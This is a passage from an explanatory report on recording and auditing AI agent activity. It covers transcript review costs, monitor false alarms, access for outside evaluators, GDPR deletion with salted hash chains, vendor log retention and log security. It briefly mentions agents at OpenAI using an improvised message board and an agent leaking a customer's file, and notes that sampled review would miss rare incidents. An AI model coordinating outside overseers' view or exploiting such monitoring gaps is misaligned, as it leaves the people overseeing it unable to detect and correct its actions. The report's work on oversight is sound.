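Investigators can't answer the questions people usually ask after an incident from the cheapest log alone. It shows that the office agent sent the courier a message at 14:03, but not its contents or whether the customer's file contained a warning. If nobody has the message, an investigator who knows all of it except the house number could try 14 and 41 and see which gives the recorded digest, but that works only when very little is left to guess. A reference to the customer's file leads to today's version unless the company also keeps old ones.

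### The cost of reading

Without repeats, the 10,000 runs produce 1.1 billion tokens a day. A person who reads 20,000 tokens an hour would need five and a half hours for one run, so the company would need nearly 7,000 full-time readers to keep up. A model priced at $1 per million tokens could read everything for $1,100 a day, or about $400,000 a year, which is more than thirty times the cost of the largest store.

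Reading a random 1% of runs would cost only $11 a day and would be a good way to find widespread behaviour. If 1,200 agents were using an improvised message board, as at OpenAI, the sample would contain about 12 of them. But it would have a 99% chance of missing a single run in which an agent leaked a customer's file. A better plan is to read every run in which an agent made a payment, deleted something or sent something, and to sample the rest.

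People still have to check what the model flags. In tests by Dai and colleagues, Claude wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. At that rate, the company would get 500 false alarms a day. If each took 20 minutes to dismiss, the work would occupy about 21 people, who would cost far more than the model.

Letting outsiders read the records is harder to arrange, because the records contain company secrets. METR, two of whose researchers helped examine OpenAI's transcripts, has published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of the most advanced AI. An outside assessor needs permission to read the records and enough model capacity to process them. Reading a year of the records from the fleet described above just once would take about 400 billion tokens, and a frontier developer's own agents may well produce much more. METR says the companies it has worked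 with, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have given it tokens as well as access. If the transcripts can't leave the company, the assessor may also have to read them with the company's own models, which could have the same faults the assessor is looking for.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which had recently had to publicly ask OpenAI for its agents' traces.

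Outside readers still have to take much of the first results on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a silent omission, but nobody else can check how METR weighed the missing evidence. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

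OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### A customer asks for deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) conflicts with much of what an investigator wants. Companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. A possible future need is too vague to count as a purpose. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

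People can also ask a company to erase their data. Suppose Maria's company is in the EU, and three months after the lost parcel, the customer at 41 Mill Lane asks it to delete everything it holds about her. The company normally has one month to respond.

The company can refuse to delete data it needs for a legal claim, so it can keep the records of her address while it is still in a dispute with the courier. It can also keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, such as invoices. An American record-keeping rule wouldn't qualify. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs wouldn't apply either, because an agent that books deliveries isn't high-risk. Once the dispute is over, the company probably has to delete her address from the agent's log.

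In the earlier example of a three-record chain, blanking out the address in record 1 would break the link to record 2, and an auditor would see the same failure that a forgery would cause.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered a similar problem in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. The guidelines say that organisations can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for ignoring people's rights. They add that an organisation that didn't build in a way to delete data may have to delete the whole chain.

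A company can avoid this by keeping the text out of the chain from the start. For each piece of text m, the harness picks a long random number s, called a salt, and calculates:

c = H(s ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that the harness joins the two before hashing them. Deletion then works like this:

1. The harness saves m and s in an ordinary database and puts only c in the chain.
2. If an auditor wants to check the address, the company shows m and s, and the auditor recalculates c.
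3. When the customer asks for deletion, the company deletes m and s, and adds a record to the chain that gives the date and the reason.

The chain can still be verified because c never changes. Without the salt, someone could recover the address from its digest by guessing. In a country with 30 million addresses, a computer that tries ten million a second could find the right one within three seconds.

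After the deletion, the company can still prove that its agent sent the courier a message at 14:03, but not which address the message contained. A dishonest company might use a deletion request as an excuse to remove awkward evidence, so somebody outside the team that runs the agent should approve each deletion.

Another method is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. This helps with old backups, where individual records are difficult to find and delete. But the company has to find every copy of the key, and the harness has to identify whose data it is encrypting. Identifying the person is easy for one customer's file but much harder for a search that returns fifty customers, or for an email in which the customer mentions her husband's illness.

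Digests that other parties hold may be less of a problem. In a September 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A timestamping authority that has only a salted digest is probably in that position. But the courier has the address itself, so the company would normally have to tell it about the deletion.

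Britain's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It holds organisations responsible for how their agents use personal data, and warns against defining an agent's purposes so broadly that it can process more data than it needs. Guidance from Spain's data protection authority in February 2026 recommends separating an agent's memory by user and task. Both points also apply to logs. A company that keeps transcripts to investigate incidents can't assume that it may also use them to train a model or rate its staff.

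### When the vendor's copy has gone

The model vendor's log is one of the few copies that an operator can't edit, but the vendor usually deletes it soon. Under its standard terms in 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI kept the text of developers' API calls for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep text it had flagged as a breach of its rules for up to two years, but an ordinary mistake, such as sending a parcel to the wrong address, probably wouldn't be flagged.

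If an agent makes a mistake on 1 March and the customer complains on 1 August, the vendor will have deleted its ordinary copy about four months earlier. Under zero-retention terms, the vendor would never have kept one. It may still have billing data showing that the account made 50 calls on the afternoon of 1 March, which would support the claim that a run took place but would not show its content.

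Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want their AI vendor to keep no record of their calls, because that leaves one fewer copy of their clients' secrets. But then there is no independent record to confirm the customer's own log. The vendor could partly solve this by signing a digest of each call's input and output and returning it to the customer, without keeping the text. The customer could later prove what the model had received, but could also leave out a call unless the vendor numbered the digests.

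An operator on ordinary terms should ask the vendor to preserve its data as soon as it suspects a problem, even before it understands the cause, because the vendor can't preserve data that has already been deleted.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can also stop a vendor from deleting records. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, feared that users were deleting chats that contained their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete.

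The order covered most consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary developer accounts. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers with zero-retention terms, whose text OpenAI never stored. OpenAI objected that complying meant breaking its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. Wang separately ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

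For someone harmed by an agent, an order like this could preserve evidence that the vendor would routinely delete. But getting this order took a large lawsuit, and it preserved the private conversations of a vast number of people because a few of those conversations might be relevant. An order limited to one account and one week would be just as useful in most agent investigations.

### What a thief would find

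A full record of an agent's work is also attractive to thieves. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

Agents make this worse because they read files that nobody meant to log. When the coding agent at PocketOS found an access token, the token became part of the model's input. In a log that saves the full input of every call, a token that the agent reads in its fifth round could appear 45 times.

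The records also capture information about the people who instruct the agents. Maria's log might show how long she spent on each job, what she didn't know how to do, and that she once asked the agent about sick leave. A manager could use the log to assess her, even though it was meant for investigating agents. In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour or performance, so a company there may have to negotiate with its works council before it turns the log on.

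### Keeping less, and opening it less often

The simplest response is selective capture, in which the harness saves the full text of payments, deletions and outgoing messages, but only salted digests and references for routine searches. This keeps a lot of personal data out of the records, but the company has to know in advance which steps will matter. For example, if a sub-agent reads a confidentiality warning during a routine search and fails to pass it on, the records will contain only a digest and a reference for the decisive step.

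A company can instead keep full records of every action for a short time, and after that only of the important ones. For the fleet above, 90 days of text would take about 400 GB. This suits errors that people notice quickly, but not the bank whose customer complains after five months.

Redaction works well for secrets with a recognisable format, such as most access tokens, and less well for a password in an ordinary sentence. But the harness shouldn't just blank secrets out. Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations partly by matching credentials, which they couldn't have done if the credentials had been blanked out. Replacing each token with a digest made with a secret key would let the company see where the same token appears without exposing it. To compare tokens with another company, it would have to recalculate the digests with a key that both share.

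Encryption protects a stolen log only if the thief doesn't also get the key. A company can split the key into three parts, any two of which open the log, and give one each to the head of security, the data protection officer and a staff representative. No manager could then browse Maria's history alone. But reaching two holders at night can be slow, so a company that wants to judge an alert within 30 minutes, as OpenAI does, needs holders who can be reached at any hour. Automatic monitoring also has to read the text before the harness encrypts it.

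A business with 20 runs a day would store about 3 GB of text a year, which costs almost nothing. The main expense is the work of separating the text from the hash chain, managing keys and answering deletion requests. If that takes a developer ten days at $600 a day, the business would pay $6,000, about the same as a company with 500 times as many runs. A small operator would probably do better to save each run as an ordinary file that only two people can open, copy the records of payments and deletions to an outside account, and delete the rest on a fixed date. Without a hash chain, the business might be unable to prove in a dispute that its files were unaltered, but it would at least have records to present.
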